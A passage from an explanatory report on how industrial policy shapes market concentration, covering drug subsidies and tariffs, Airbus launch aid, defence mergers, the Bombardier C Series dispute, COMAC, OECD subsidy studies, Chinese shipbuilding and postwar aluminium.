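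IANS's *Centre's PLI scheme gives booster shot to pharma and medtech sector* (2026) reports the government's own figures. By June 2026 companies had invested 52.1 billion rupees, more than the 43.3 billion they had promised, and had opened 39 projects that make 28 active ingredients, including penicillin G, an antibiotic that India had largely imported.

Since 39 projects cover 28 ingredients, at least 17 ingredients have only one project each. For those, the scheme may have reduced dependence on China by creating a single Indian producer. That still adds a supplier, and it serves the government's aim, which was about where production takes place. Some of the investment might have happened without the subsidies, because the pandemic made drug companies everywhere look for suppliers outside China. A better test will come when the payments end and the new factories have to compete with Chinese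 prices without subsidies.

The government is planning a successor scheme worth 70 billion rupees, which may also pay existing plants, according to Business Standard's *₹7,000 crore bulk-drug scheme in the works to boost value chain* (2026). Paying existing plants would help established producers survive a period of low Chinese prices, but some of the money would go to output they would have produced anyway, as with a price floor for rare earths.

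### The American drug tariffs

In April 2026 President Trump announced a 100% tariff on many imported patented drugs and their ingredients, on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance and Procedures for Implementing Tariff Adjustments for Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2026) gives two starting dates: July 31 for a list of named companies and September 29 for all others. The named companies were large, so the tariff was scheduled to apply to them two months before their smaller rivals.

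Many of the large companies had already negotiated to avoid the full tariff. From the autumn of 2025, the administration made deals with individual companies that agreed to build factories in the United States and lower their American prices towards those in other rich countries. Serebrov, in *Rx tariff just around the corner*, expected most or all of the 17 large companies that would face the tariff first to pay a much lower rate or nothing.

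Smaller companies can also apply for an agreement, but they have less to offer. A company whose only medicine is made by a contractor in Europe may not be able to afford an American plant. If it pays the full tariff and a larger rival with a competing treatment doesn't, the rival has a cost advantage similar to a subsidy. The small company might then sell its drug to the rival. A patented drug normally has one seller, so any loss of competition would be between rival treatments, not between sellers of the same drug.

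Some tariff exemptions favour small biotechnology companies, which develop many of the products covered. Medicines solely for rare diseases, and cell and gene therapies, can enter the United States duty-free if they come from a country with a US trade agreement or meet an urgent health need. Open Magazine's *US Exempts Select Indian Speciality Drugs From 100% Pharmaceutical Tariff* (2026) lists India among 20 eligible jurisdictions.

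Generic drugs remain exempt for now. In July 2026 Trump announced a plan to keep their tariff at zero for two years, then raise it to 100% and later 200%, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump unveils phased tariffs on generic drugs to boost US production*. The administration hopes that companies will use the two years to move production to the United States. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Trump plans 100% tariffs on imported generic drugs. Here's what experts say* (2026) warned of higher costs and strained supplies, with no guarantee that production would move. The risk is greatest for the cheapest medicines, because a foreign company that earns a few cents on each pill has little reason to build an American factory and may stop selling to the United States instead.

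## What did state support do to competition among aircraft makers?

European governments created Airbus to end American dominance in large airliners, and it is now one of the two companies that supply nearly all of them. But fewer firms make large jets today than before Airbus existed. Launch aid, the government loans that financed Airbus, explains part of that decline. Defence mergers that the US government encouraged and a trade complaint that Boeing filed against a much smaller company also contributed.

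### Why so few firms make airliners

A new airliner costs so much to develop, relative to the number airlines buy, that the market for each size of aircraft has room for only one or two designs. Boeing spent more than $15 billion and almost eight years on the 787 before delivering the first one, according to the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2018). Spread over 1,000 aircraft, that is $15 million per aircraft. If two firms each spent that much on rival designs and split the same sales, it would be $30 million per aircraft.

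Aircraft makers' unit costs also fall with experience, as they do in chipmaking. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) uses an industry estimate that implies direct production costs fall about 13% each time a firm's total output of a model doubles. A successful design sells for around twenty years, so an early lead can last far longer than it did in memory chips.

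Sales of large passenger jets are small by the standards of most industries. From 1958 to 1984, manufacturers worldwide delivered 8,443 of them, or about 310 a year, spread over more than 20 models. Many of those models did not compete with each other, because an airline loses money if it flies a large aircraft half empty or a long-range one on short routes.

In the early 1970s, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas brought out three-engine jets of similar size, the L-1011 and the DC-10, in a market with little room for both. Combined deliveries fell from 96 in 1973 to 25 in 1977. Both companies lost a lot of money, and Lockheed left the airliner business in the 1980s. Airbus had delivered only 42 aircraft by the end of 1977, so it can't have caused most of those early losses.

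### How launch aid built Airbus

In 1970 Boeing made 60% of the world's large passenger jets, Douglas 26%, and all European manufacturers combined 13%. These figures come from *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy. European governments feared that the new Boeing 747 would make American dominance permanent, and no private investor was ready to finance a rival.

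According to *How Airbus took off* in Works in Progress, France, Britain and Germany agreed in 1967 to pay the whole development cost of a "European Airbus". The consortium was formally created in 1970. Britain made the wings, France the cockpit, Germany much of the fuselage and Spain the horizontal tail. The governments wanted to preserve their national aircraft industries as well as compete with Boeing.

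Launch aid is a loan that the manufacturer repays through a royalty on each aircraft it sells. If a government lends $1 billion for a new model and collects $2.5 million per sale, it recovers its money after 400 sales, leaving interest aside. If airlines buy only 200, the government loses half the loan, and the manufacturer owes nothing more. A bank would charge a high interest rate for that risk, but the governments backing Airbus charged less than commercial lenders. American Compass (2023) puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018. Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its launch.

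State money did not guarantee sales. Britain and France also paid for Concorde, but airlines took only 14. France supported the Mercure, a short-range jet, but airlines took only 10. *How Airbus took off* attributes Airbus's success mainly to its attention to what airlines wanted. Judging launch aid by Airbus alone means considering only the most successful of several attempts.

### Did Airbus add a competitor or replace one?

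Baldwin and Krugman tried to work out what would have happened without Airbus. They modelled competition between its first aircraft, the A300, and the Boeing 767, treating the two as identical products. Each firm paid $1.5 billion to start, learned from its own output, and chose how many aircraft to make, as in the Cournot model. They then adjusted the remaining figures until the model matched the price, total sales and market shares of 1984. To match them, they had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17% higher than Boeing's at the same level of experience.

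In this model, Airbus lost money on the A300 even if its governments required no return on their investment, so it would not have entered the market without support. Boeing would have been the only supplier, and a 767 would have cost $69 million in 1984 instead of $50 million. The table shows who gained and lost from Airbus's entry, in billions of 1974 dollars.

| | Europe | United States | Rest of the world |
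|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain from lower prices | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Cost of the subsidy | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in Boeing's profit | 0 | −5.3 | 0 |
| Net effect | About 0 | −3.0 | 1.8 |

The three regions together lose about $1.2 billion. Buyers gain from competition, but two firms now pay to develop similar aircraft, and each learns from building only part of the total output.

The outcome for Europe depends heavily on how strongly airlines respond to prices, which Baldwin and Krugman had to estimate roughly. With a price elasticity of 1.57 instead of 2, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion. With an elasticity of 2.5, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and European buyers gain about $1 billion. The United States loses in all of these cases.

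Two economists who commented on the paper questioned its assumptions. Richard Harris objected that it treated Boeing as unsubsidised, although many people outside the United States regarded Boeing's military work as a subsidy. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered this part of the market if Airbus had not, in which case launch aid would have replaced an American competitor with a European one. Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, also calibrated a model of the industry to study Airbus's effects, and any such model depends on an assumption about which firms would have been in the market without Airbus.

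Actual market shares suggest that Airbus did some of both. The first two rows below use the deliveries that Baldwin and Krugman list, and the last two use the European Commission's estimates from its review of Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. The two sets are not strictly comparable.

| | Boeing | McDonnell Douglas | Airbus | Others | HHI by firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 60% | 26% | 0 | 13% | About 4,400 |
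| 1984 | 54% | 17% | 18% | 12% | About 3,500 |
| 1997, before the merger | 64% | 6% | 30% | 0 | About 5,000 |
| 1997, after the merger | 70% | – | 30% | 0 | 5,800 |

Boeing's share was about as high in 1997 as in 1970. Airbus gained mostly at the expense of McDonnell Douglas and the smaller European manufacturers. Launch aid to Airbus therefore probably hastened the decline of Boeing's weaker rivals, but it also produced the one rival strong enough to last.

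Counting Europe as one producer, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from about 7,700 in 1970 to 5,800 in 1997, as Europe intended. Measured by firm, however, the HHI rose. Airbus ended American dominance, but airlines did not end up with more suppliers.

Having fewer firms did not necessarily weaken competition. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used worldwide prices and sales of wide-body aircraft from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how airlines choose between models, then calculated the profit margins that would make each firm's prices its best choice. If firms compete on price and don't learn from experience, the average margin fell from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s. Lockheed had left by then, but Airbus and Boeing each offered more models, and airlines could buy more used aircraft. When the estimates allowed for learning,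 margins no longer fell steadily, but they were lowest in the years after new aircraft arrived.

### Limits on aircraft subsidies

In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support at 33% of an aircraft's development cost. They also banned production subsidies and required Airbus to repay its loans as it sold each aircraft rather than at the end of the loan. Irwin and Pavcnik found that both Boeing's and Airbus's prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement. Their simulations suggest that a 5% rise in the cost of making one more aircraft would raise prices by about that much.

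Irwin and Pavcnik compared prices before and after the agreement. They allowed for economic growth, fuel prices and concentration, but had no similar market without an agreement to compare. If their estimate is right, airlines had been receiving part of the subsidy through lower prices.

The agreement did not end the dispute. The World Trade Organization later ruled against support for both companies, and the United States and the European Union imposed tariffs on each other's goods, then in 2021 suspended them for five years.

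Launch aid also helped finance the A380, which Airbus designed to challenge the 747. Governments were expected to cover about a third of its development cost, then estimated at $12 billion. Irwin and Pavcnik predicted that the A380 would take up to 14.8 percentage points from the 747's share of the long-range market, but would hurt sales of Airbus's own wide-body aircraft even more. Subsidising an existing firm's new model therefore differs from subsidising a new competitor, because the model takes some of its sales from the firm's other products. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering about 250.

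### The mergers that the Pentagon encouraged

The 1997 merger that left two makers of large airliners was due in large part to a decline in military work. American defence spending fell after the Cold War, and in 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, warned leading contractors at a dinner that there would not be enough work for all of them. The Pentagon also began to reimburse some of the costs of merging, provided the government saved money overall. Northrop bought Grumman, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta. In November 1996 the Pentagon eliminated McDonnell Douglas from the competition to develop the Joint Strike Fighter, and the following month the company agreed to merge with Boeing.

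The US Federal Trade Commission approved Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas without conditions because it no longer considered McDonnell Douglas a serious competitor for airliner orders. The European Commission approved it only after Boeing agreed to drop its exclusive supply contracts with three American airlines. The policy of encouraging defence mergers thus removed the third airliner maker as a side effect, though McDonnell Douglas was already weak.

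The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts the American contractors that remained in each field.

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If firms had equal shares, a fall from eight aircraft makers to three would raise the HHI, a measure of market concentration, from 1,250 to about 3,300. The whole decline in aircraft and missiles happened by 1998. Across aerospace and defence, the number of prime contractors (those that deal directly with the Pentagon) fell from 51 to 5.

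Some of these firms would have disappeared anyway. A company that loses one of the few competitions for a new fighter may not be able to keep its designers until the next one. The department cites a study that found defence mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year when budgets were falling and $4.5 billion during the nine years of budget growth after the attacks of September 2001. Government encouragement probably made the mergers quicker and easier, but budget cuts were the main reason for them.

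The Pentagon wanted fewer contractors, so the result was consistent with its aim, but it also wanted to limit consolidation. In 1998 it supported the Justice Department's lawsuit to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and it has sometimes paid to keep two suppliers, as with fighter engines.

By 2022 the Pentagon regretted how far consolidation had gone. It reported that studies had not shown a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, but it warned that having few suppliers can weaken innovation, make shortages more likely and keep newcomers out. Only 15–40% of spending on major weapons and equipment went through contracts with at least two bidders, compared with 50–60% of all Pentagon spending. The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) described "extreme consolidation" as a risk to national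 and economic security. The department promised closer scrutiny of mergers and more help for new and small firms, although a new firm can't easily replace a maker of fighter aircraft.

### Boeing's complaint about the C Series

The Canadian company Bombardier launched the C Series in 2008 to compete with the smallest Boeing and Airbus airliners. Development cost about $6 billion, and by 2017 Quebec's provincial investment fund owned 38% of the programme. In April 2016 the American airline Delta ordered 75 of the smaller version, the CS100, with an option to buy 50 more.

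In April 2017, Boeing filed a complaint alleging that Bombardier had received billions of dollars in illegal subsidies and was selling the jets to Delta for $19.6 million each, far below their production cost (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2018). The US Commerce Department found that Bombardier had received subsidies and sold below fair value. It set final rates of 79.82% for dumping and 212.39% for subsidies, or about 292% in total (Williams, 2018, *ITC Strikes Down Commerce Determination on Bombardier*). At the price Boeing alleged, the duties would have raised the cost of each jet to about $77 million.

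Those duties could take effect only if the US International Trade Commission, a separate agency, found that the imports harmed or threatened an American industry. In October 2017, before the commission ruled, Bombardier agreed to transfer a controlling 50.01% stake in the programme to Airbus. Airbus would pay no cash but would handle purchasing, sales and customer support. Airbus (2017) also announced a second assembly line at its site in Alabama. Bombardier promised to cover up to $700 million of the programme's cash shortfalls over the first three years.

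Assembling the CSeries in the United States offered a way around the duties, and Airbus already had a factory there. Lampert and Hepher (2017) noted in *Airbus takes control of Bombardier CSeries in rebuff to U.S. threat* that the jet had won few recent orders because airlines doubted its future. Airbus could reassure those airlines and negotiate lower prices from suppliers.

In January 2018 the four trade commissioners voted unanimously against Boeing. According to FlightGlobal's *Bombardier's trade court win came down to seat count*, Delta had not considered a new Boeing for the routes it had in mind because the smallest models, with 126 and 138 seats, were too large. The CS100 has 108 seats. No C Series jet had entered the United States during the period the commissioners examined, so they had to judge a threat of future harm. The duties never took effect, but the sale to Airbus went ahead,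 and Airbus took control on July 1 (Airbus 2018).

Boeing's complaint helped Airbus, its main rival, acquire a new, fuel-efficient aircraft without an upfront payment, but it was probably not the only cause. USITC's final report, *100- to 150-Seat Large Civil Aircraft from Canada* (2018), records Bombardier's statement that its talks with Airbus began in 2015, two years before the complaint. Bombardier had an interest in presenting the deal as a normal business decision, but its weak sales make the claim credible. The threat of duties is a more likely explanation for the deal's timing and generous terms than Bombardier's need for a partner.

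According to the report, only three companies in the world made jets with 100 to 150 seats and a range of at least 2,900 nautical miles. After the sale, Airbus controlled two of the three product lines. If each line had a third of the market, the HHI by controlling owner would have risen from 3,333 to 5,556. Production became less geographically concentrated, however, because factories in both Quebec and Alabama would assemble the jet, which Airbus renamed the A220. Canadian support kept the aircraft in production, but Bombardier left the business, selling its remaining stake in 2020.

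The sale also encouraged Boeing to look for a similar deal. In 2018 it agreed to buy control of the airliner business of Embraer, a Brazilian maker of smaller jets, but abandoned the purchase in 2020. If Boeing had completed it, Airbus and Boeing would each have absorbed one of the two most experienced potential challengers.

### COMAC's attempt to become the third supplier

China's government founded COMAC in 2008 to build large airliners. Its C919, which typically seats 150 to 190 passengers, entered commercial service in 2023 and competes with the most popular Airbus and Boeing models. The strategy resembles Europe's, but COMAC also has a large home market where state-owned airlines buy most of the aircraft.

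COMAC was a small producer at the start of 2026. During 2025 it cut that year's delivery target for its C919 jet from 75 to 25, while Airbus and Boeing together delivered well over 1,000 aircraft. Nearly all C919s fly for Chinese airlines. In 2025 the head of Europe's aviation safety agency expected the agency to take another three to six years to approve the jet, and many foreign airlines would want that approval before buying.

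If COMAC eventually won 10% of the world market and the other two firms split the rest equally, the HHI would be 4,150, compared with 5,000 for an even duopoly. ITIF argues that this would harm airline customers because subsidised competitors would take sales from Boeing, leaving it less money to develop better aircraft. Baldwin and Krugman's results partly support this, since Airbus's entry cost Boeing billions in profit. But buyers in every region gained from lower prices in their model, which did not include any effect on later inventions. The overall effect on customers therefore depends heavily on how much competition slows or speeds up new designs, which neither source measures.

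COMAC depends on foreign suppliers it could lose, a risk Airbus did not have to fear. COMAC's C919 uses engines from CFM, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the US and Safran of France. The US government suspended some licences to export engine technology to COMAC in the spring of 2025 and restored them in July. China is developing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, but until it is ready, American officials can slow the most heavily backed challenger to Airbus and Boeing by withholding licences.

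## How common is this outcome?

The cases described are known partly because they are surprising, so they can't show how often industrial policy makes an industry more concentrated. Broader data on subsidies suggest this is not the usual result. Among large manufacturers, concentration by firm stayed roughly level in most industries, and subsidies often brought in new firms. But these data cover little besides subsidies, while several of the famous cases involved price floors, safety rules or duties.

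### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Suppose governments run 1,000 programmes, and 50 of them produce the opposite of the intended market structure. If economists study 40% of those 50 but only 2% of the other 950, the literature will cover 20 programmes that backfired and 19 that did not. A reader would conclude that about half of all programmes backfire, when the true rate is 5%.

The choice of cases can mislead in other ways. *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) reviews a century of government support for shipbuilding. Japan, South Korea and China each went from a small share of the world market to the largest. The United States protected its shipyards for decades without making them competitive, European governments spent heavily but still lost ground to Japan and South Korea, and Brazil's programme of the late 1970s failed. Anyone who picked three of these countries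 could support almost any conclusion. Looking only at rare earths would also mislead, because their refining became slightly less concentrated by country in 2025 while refining of most other critical minerals became more concentrated.

Even a complete list of programmes would not show how often policy causes this outcome, because rising development costs would probably have removed many makers of DRAM and airliners anyway. Researchers therefore try to estimate a policy's effect by comparing firms or industries that received more support with similar ones that received less.

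### Subsidies to the largest manufacturers

The broadest study of this kind is *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers 482 of the world's largest manufacturers in 14 industries, including steel, cars, chips, aircraft and solar panels, from 2005 to 2022. These firms account for at least two-thirds of sales or capacity in each industry. About 55% are based in OECD countries and a third in China.

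The data include grants, tax concessions and cheap loans. Governments seldom publish the value of a cheap loan, so the OECD estimated it by comparing the interest each firm paid with what a lender would normally charge a borrower in the same financial position.

Governments may support firms that are already growing or rescue ones that are failing, and either habit would distort a simple comparison of firms. The OECD economists used two methods to address this. One relies on an instrumental variable, a factor that changes a firm's subsidies but should not affect its performance in any other way. The other estimates how much support each firm would be expected to receive given its characteristics, then gives more weight to firms whose actual support was unusual for similar firms.

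Both methods show that subsidies raise market shares. If a firm's subsidies rise by 1% of its revenue relative to its competitors' subsidies, its share of the world market grows by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. That is large for these industries, where a typical firm's share changes by about 0.12 points a year. A firm with an advantage worth 3% of revenue would gain 0.12 to 0.39 points a year, or roughly one to four points over a decade if the effect stayed the same.

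The extra sales did not come from better production, since subsidies had either no effect or a negative effect on productivity growth, depending on the method. They had no clear effect on profits or on investment relative to existing plant, although firms invested somewhat more in total. The OECD economists think recipients probably used the money to cut prices or to discourage competitors from investing. Tax concessions did better than other subsidies and were often linked to higher investment and productivity. Cheap loans did worse, perhaps because many governments use them to rescue struggling companies.

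The OECD later estimated how much of the change in market shares this effect could explain. It multiplied the estimated effect by each firm's subsidy advantage and compared the result with the share the firm had gained or lost. Subsidies explained about 22% of the gains of firms that grew between 2005 and 2023, and 59% of the gains of firms based in China.

These percentages are rough because the estimated effect varied threefold between methods. The data also omit an important form of support, government share purchases on terms that private investors would not accept. The OECD believes this omission leads it to understate subsidies, especially in China. Still, if subsidies explain only about a fifth of growing firms' gains, most changes in market share had other causes.

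### How subsidised firms can grow without raising concentration

The OECD also calculated each industry's HHI from the shares of the firms in its data. Concentration did not grow in most of the 14 industries. Subsidies could still have raised recipients' market shares, because the effect on the HHI depends on which firms lose sales.

Suppose a subsidised firm with a share of b takes t percentage points from a rival with a share of a. The HHI then changes by

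2t(b − a + t)

When one firm takes market share from another, the HHI rises only if the winner ends up larger than the loser was at the start. In a market split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 3,000. A subsidy that shifts five points from the largest firm to the smallest lowers it to 2,750, while one that shifts five points from the smallest to the largest raises it to 3,350.

Many of the firms that gained market share were Chinese companies that displaced established producers elsewhere. Large shifts of this kind can leave concentration by firm unchanged. According to the OECD, concentration by country rose between 2005 and 2024 in solar panels, shipbuilding, steel and aluminium, as the share of sales held by Chinese companies grew. In steel and aluminium, concentration by firm did not rise noticeably.

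A government that wanted its buyers to depend less on a single country would consider that a failure, even though competition between firms had not weakened. Some of the OECD's estimates also show that subsidies raise the market shares of big firms more than those of small ones, which would increase concentration in the longer run if nothing offset it.

Shipbuilding became much more concentrated by firm. Rolling stock (trains and carriages), wind turbines and solar panels also became more concentrated, but less so. Mergers explain part of the rise in shipbuilding, rolling stock and wind turbines. China's two main train makers, the state-owned CNR and CSR, merged in 2015, and its two largest shipbuilding groups, the state-owned CSSC and CSIC, merged in 2019.

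A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If one group has 15% of a market and another has 10%, merging them adds 300 points immediately, even though no customer has changed supplier. In the Chinese cases, the government owned both sides and wanted larger companies, so it intended this part of the increase, which was not a side effect of its subsidies.

Solar panels are harder to explain this way. The industry received more subsidies relative to revenue than any other in the OECD's data. Producers built far more capacity than the market needed, prices fell, and in 2024 many companies lost money and cut jobs. If the weakest producers now close or sell out, concentration may rise further. That would be a delayed effect of the subsidies, like the exits in the entry model when a grant to every firm ends.

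### Chinese shipbuilding, from too many firms to fewer

Shipbuilding has already been through both stages. In 2002 China's premier, Zhu Rongji, said the country hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015. Later plans set output and capacity targets, which the industry met years early. Their main aim was tonnage rather than a particular number of firms.

Several kinds of support followed. Cheap coastal land and quick licences made it easier to open a shipyard, and low-interest loans and tax breaks made it cheaper to expand one. Cheap steel lowered the cost of building ships, and export credits made them easier to sell.

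*Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025), by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, who also wrote the shipbuilding history, estimates the value of this support and what would have happened without it. Official records don't show most of the subsidies, so the economists inferred them by working out each shipyard's costs from its behaviour, using data from 1998 to 2014 on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards. After 2006, Chinese yards suddenly began to build, expand and open as if their costs had dropped, and the economists attributed the drop to government support.

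Any other advantage that appeared in China at the same time would also be counted as a subsidy. New technology is an unlikely explanation, though, because Japanese and South Korean production costs showed no similar break and the result held for yards that existed before 2001.

China spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on subsidies between 2006 and 2013, equal to nearly half the industry's revenue. The economists then simulated the same years without them.

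| 2006–2013 | Without subsidies | With subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms that entered | 64 | 143 |
| Chinese firms that left | 43 | 38 |
| Investment by Chinese yards | 33 billion yuan | 80 billion yuan |
| China's market share | 29% | 42% |
| South Korea's market share | 48% | 39% |
| Japan's market share | 23% | 20% |

The subsidies more than doubled entry. The HHI among China's own shipyards fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013. Concentration between countries barely changed. The HHI by country, calculated from the market shares in the table, is 3,600 to 3,700 with or without the subsidies, because China's gain came mostly from South Korea, which would otherwise have led by a wide margin.

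Buyers benefited from the extra supply. From 2009 the subsidies lowered the price of bulk carriers, which transport goods such as grain and iron ore, by about 17%. But about 70% of China's additional output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. After the 2008 financial crisis, orders collapsed and many new yards stood idle. Barwick and colleagues estimate that output relative to capital would have been 19% higher in 2009–2013 without the subsidies.

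The return on subsidies depended heavily on their type. The next table shows how much extra profit and revenue Chinese shipbuilders would earn in the long run for every 100 yuan of support. Each of the first three rows covers one type of subsidy used alone.

| Subsidy | Estimated amount, 2006–2013 | Extra profit per 100 yuan | Extra revenue per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 billion yuan | 32 | 66 |
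| Production | 156 billion yuan | 50 | 153 |
| Investment | 37 billion yuan | 74 | 153 |
| All three together | 624 billion yuan | 18 | 72 |

China spent the most on entry subsidies, the least effective type. They covered 51% to 64% of the cost of opening a shipyard, depending on the province, and so attracted firms that could not have justified the cost without them. Only 49% of this money went to firms more efficient than the median, compared with 82% of production subsidies. Each yard had fixed costs of about 15 million yuan a quarter, even when it had no orders. The three types of subsidy were less effective together than any one alone, because production and investment subsidies helped keep the weak entrants in business.

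In 2009 China's government stopped approving new shipyards and gave more investment support to existing ones. In 2013 it announced a "White List" of firms that would have priority for subsidies and bank loans, and the first version named 60. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020, and the two biggest groups, CSSC and CSIC, merged.

By number of yards, China's shipbuilding industry probably remained less concentrated than before the subsidies, but control of the largest yards became more concentrated. China had more than 250 yards at the peak, after 173 new ones had opened in five years, which implies about 75 before the boom. Half of the peak number is still well above that. Comparing only 2009 with 2020 leaves out the earlier growth and could suggest that the policy reduced the number of firms.

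In the simulation, limiting subsidies after 2013 to the 56 most profitable firms returned 71 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy, compared with 37 when all firms qualified. The economists could identify 56 firms on the government's list, but only 31 of them were among the 56 most profitable. State-owned firms made up 65% of the official list and 55% of the economists' list. Officials were choosing between state-owned firms and others, which may have influenced their selection.

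Barwick and colleagues also considered whether it could have been worthwhile to subsidise entry for firms that faced high start-up barriers or could not easily borrow, and then consolidate the industry to make it less fragmented. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, they report that the extra profits were tiny compared with the cost. In their main study, they do find a possible benefit outside the industry, since cheaper shipping may have raised China's trade by about 5% a year.

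China's support for steel, cars and solar panels also produced many small firms. In contrast, concentration rose during South Korea's drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s, according to a study by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin summarised on VoxDev, a site for research on developing countries. South Korea had chosen to support a few conglomerates, so that outcome was largely by design. In both countries, market structure followed the rules on who could receive support.

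### Subsidies and concentration across countries

In their conference paper *Government Subsidies and the Landscape of Industrial Sectors*, Filippo Belloc and Antonino Lofaro studied more than 30,000 subsidy programmes, covering 105 manufacturing industries in 121 countries from 2012 to 2019. They compared how industries changed after a subsidy began with how unsubsidised industries changed over the same period. Subsidies had modest effects at best on existing firms, but direct payments to firms reduced concentration.

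In markets that one firm already dominated, however, subsidies could increase the leader's share of revenue without making it more productive or innovative. A subsidy open to all firms may therefore help challengers in a competitive industry but strengthen the leader in one that is close to a monopoly. This contrast agrees with some of the OECD's estimates for large firms, but it needs confirmation because the paper is an early version.

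A later paper by the same economists, *Subsidies, new firms, and productivity in global manufacturing*, supports the finding about entry. New firms entered subsidised industries at a higher rate, and the effect was clearest after four years. By the end of their first full year, these newcomers were about 5.5% less productive than newcomers to unsubsidised industries. They still took market share from established firms, much the same pattern as in Chinese shipbuilding.

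The type of support mattered here too. Firms that entered under tax breaks and loans without conditions were about 11% less productive than others. Subsidies that promoted exports or helped small firms invest brought in entrants that were 12% to 18% more productive. Belloc and Lofaro measured productivity from revenue, so a firm that charges higher prices looks more productive than an equally efficient firm that sells the same goods for less.

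### Gaps in the evidence

The OECD's data leave out most small firms, which could hide a rise in concentration. Suppose ten large firms each have a tenth of the sales recorded in the data, so the measured HHI is 1,000. If they actually have two-thirds of the market between them and 100 small firms split the rest equally, the true HHI is about 460. If all the small firms then close and the ten large firms divide their sales equally, the true HHI rises to 1,000 while the measured HHI stays the same. The OECD thinks errors in its market shares are unlikely to be large because its data cover the biggest producers, but the effects of a policy that harmed only small firms would be hard to detect.

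All of these studies concern subsidies. Even a perfect subsidy database would omit the 1986 price floor on memory chips, China's rare earth quotas, the American order against unapproved colchicine and Boeing's complaint about the C Series, because none of these was a subsidy. Export controls and costly safety rules can exclude firms directly, so they might concentrate industries more often than subsidies do. They might also do so less often, since no comparable study covers them.

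Concentration measures can also miss shared ownership. The shipbuilders CSSC and CSIC counted as two firms until 2019, but the Chinese state controlled both. A concentration index calculated by company would rise sharply with their merger, while one calculated by ultimate owner would not change. Market shares by company also miss large stakes that one firm holds in a competitor.

The effects may also take longer to appear than the periods these studies cover. The OECD mainly measured changes in market share in the same year as the subsidy, though it found similar results for a firm's own subsidies when it averaged over two or three years. It notes that lasting cost differences could eventually drive competitors out. Belloc and Lofaro's data cover eight years. In DRAM, most Japanese firms left at least seven years after the American price floors ended, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing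 27 years after European governments created Airbus. A study of Chinese shipbuilding with data ending in 2013 would have shown an industry that subsidies had split into many small firms, and would have missed the later closures and merger.

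## When has policy produced the structure it aimed at?

The American aluminium industry went from one producer to three in six years, largely because the government owned plants and could choose who got them. The US Air Force and NASA had no plants to sell, so they paid second suppliers directly. Both got the suppliers they wanted, but one of NASA's came to dominate.

### Aluminium after the Second World War

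From 1909 to 1940 Alcoa was the only American producer of primary aluminium, which is made from ore rather than scrap, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950). The federal government sued Alcoa for monopolisation in 1937. An appeals court ruled against the company in 1945 but put off any remedy because the government was about to dispose of its wartime plants.

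The government had spent about $620 million on those plants. Its smelters could make 1,338 million pounds of metal a year, twice as much as Alcoa's own smelters could. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 directed officials to foster competition when they disposed of surplus property. According to *Second break-up* (Hanners, 2017), some of these officials had fought Alcoa's monopoly for a decade and saw the disposal as their chance to end it. They looked for potential rivals and put creating competition ahead of recovering the government's money.

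A smelter needs a supply of alumina, the refined form of the ore, and Alcoa had made nearly all American alumina before the war. Officials therefore leased both alumina works and smelters to its rivals. In 1946 Kaiser leased one of each, along with a rolling mill. Time reported that Kaiser later bought all three for $36 million, although they had cost $90 million to build. Reynolds, a foil maker that had built its first smelters in 1941 with a government loan, leased an alumina works and a smelter in Arkansas. Its rent for the $29 million smelter started at $535,000 a year, less than 2% of the cost. Alcoa also had to license important alumina technology to its competitors for free, according to a presentation by the historian George David Smith.

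| | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser | Anaconda | HHI by firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940, production | 100% | – | – | – | 10,000 |
| 1947, production | 56% | 28% | 16% | – | 4,160 |
| January–September 1949, production | 51% | 28% | 20% | – | 3,840 |
| September 1955, smelting capacity | 44% | 26% | 26% | 4% | 3,330 |

Reynolds would have existed without the surplus plants, but its own smelters could have made only about half of what it produced in 1947. Kaiser had no smelters of its own. Alcoa lost market share even though its capacity almost tripled between 1940 and 1955. Demand grew fast enough over that period to keep its rivals' plants busy too.

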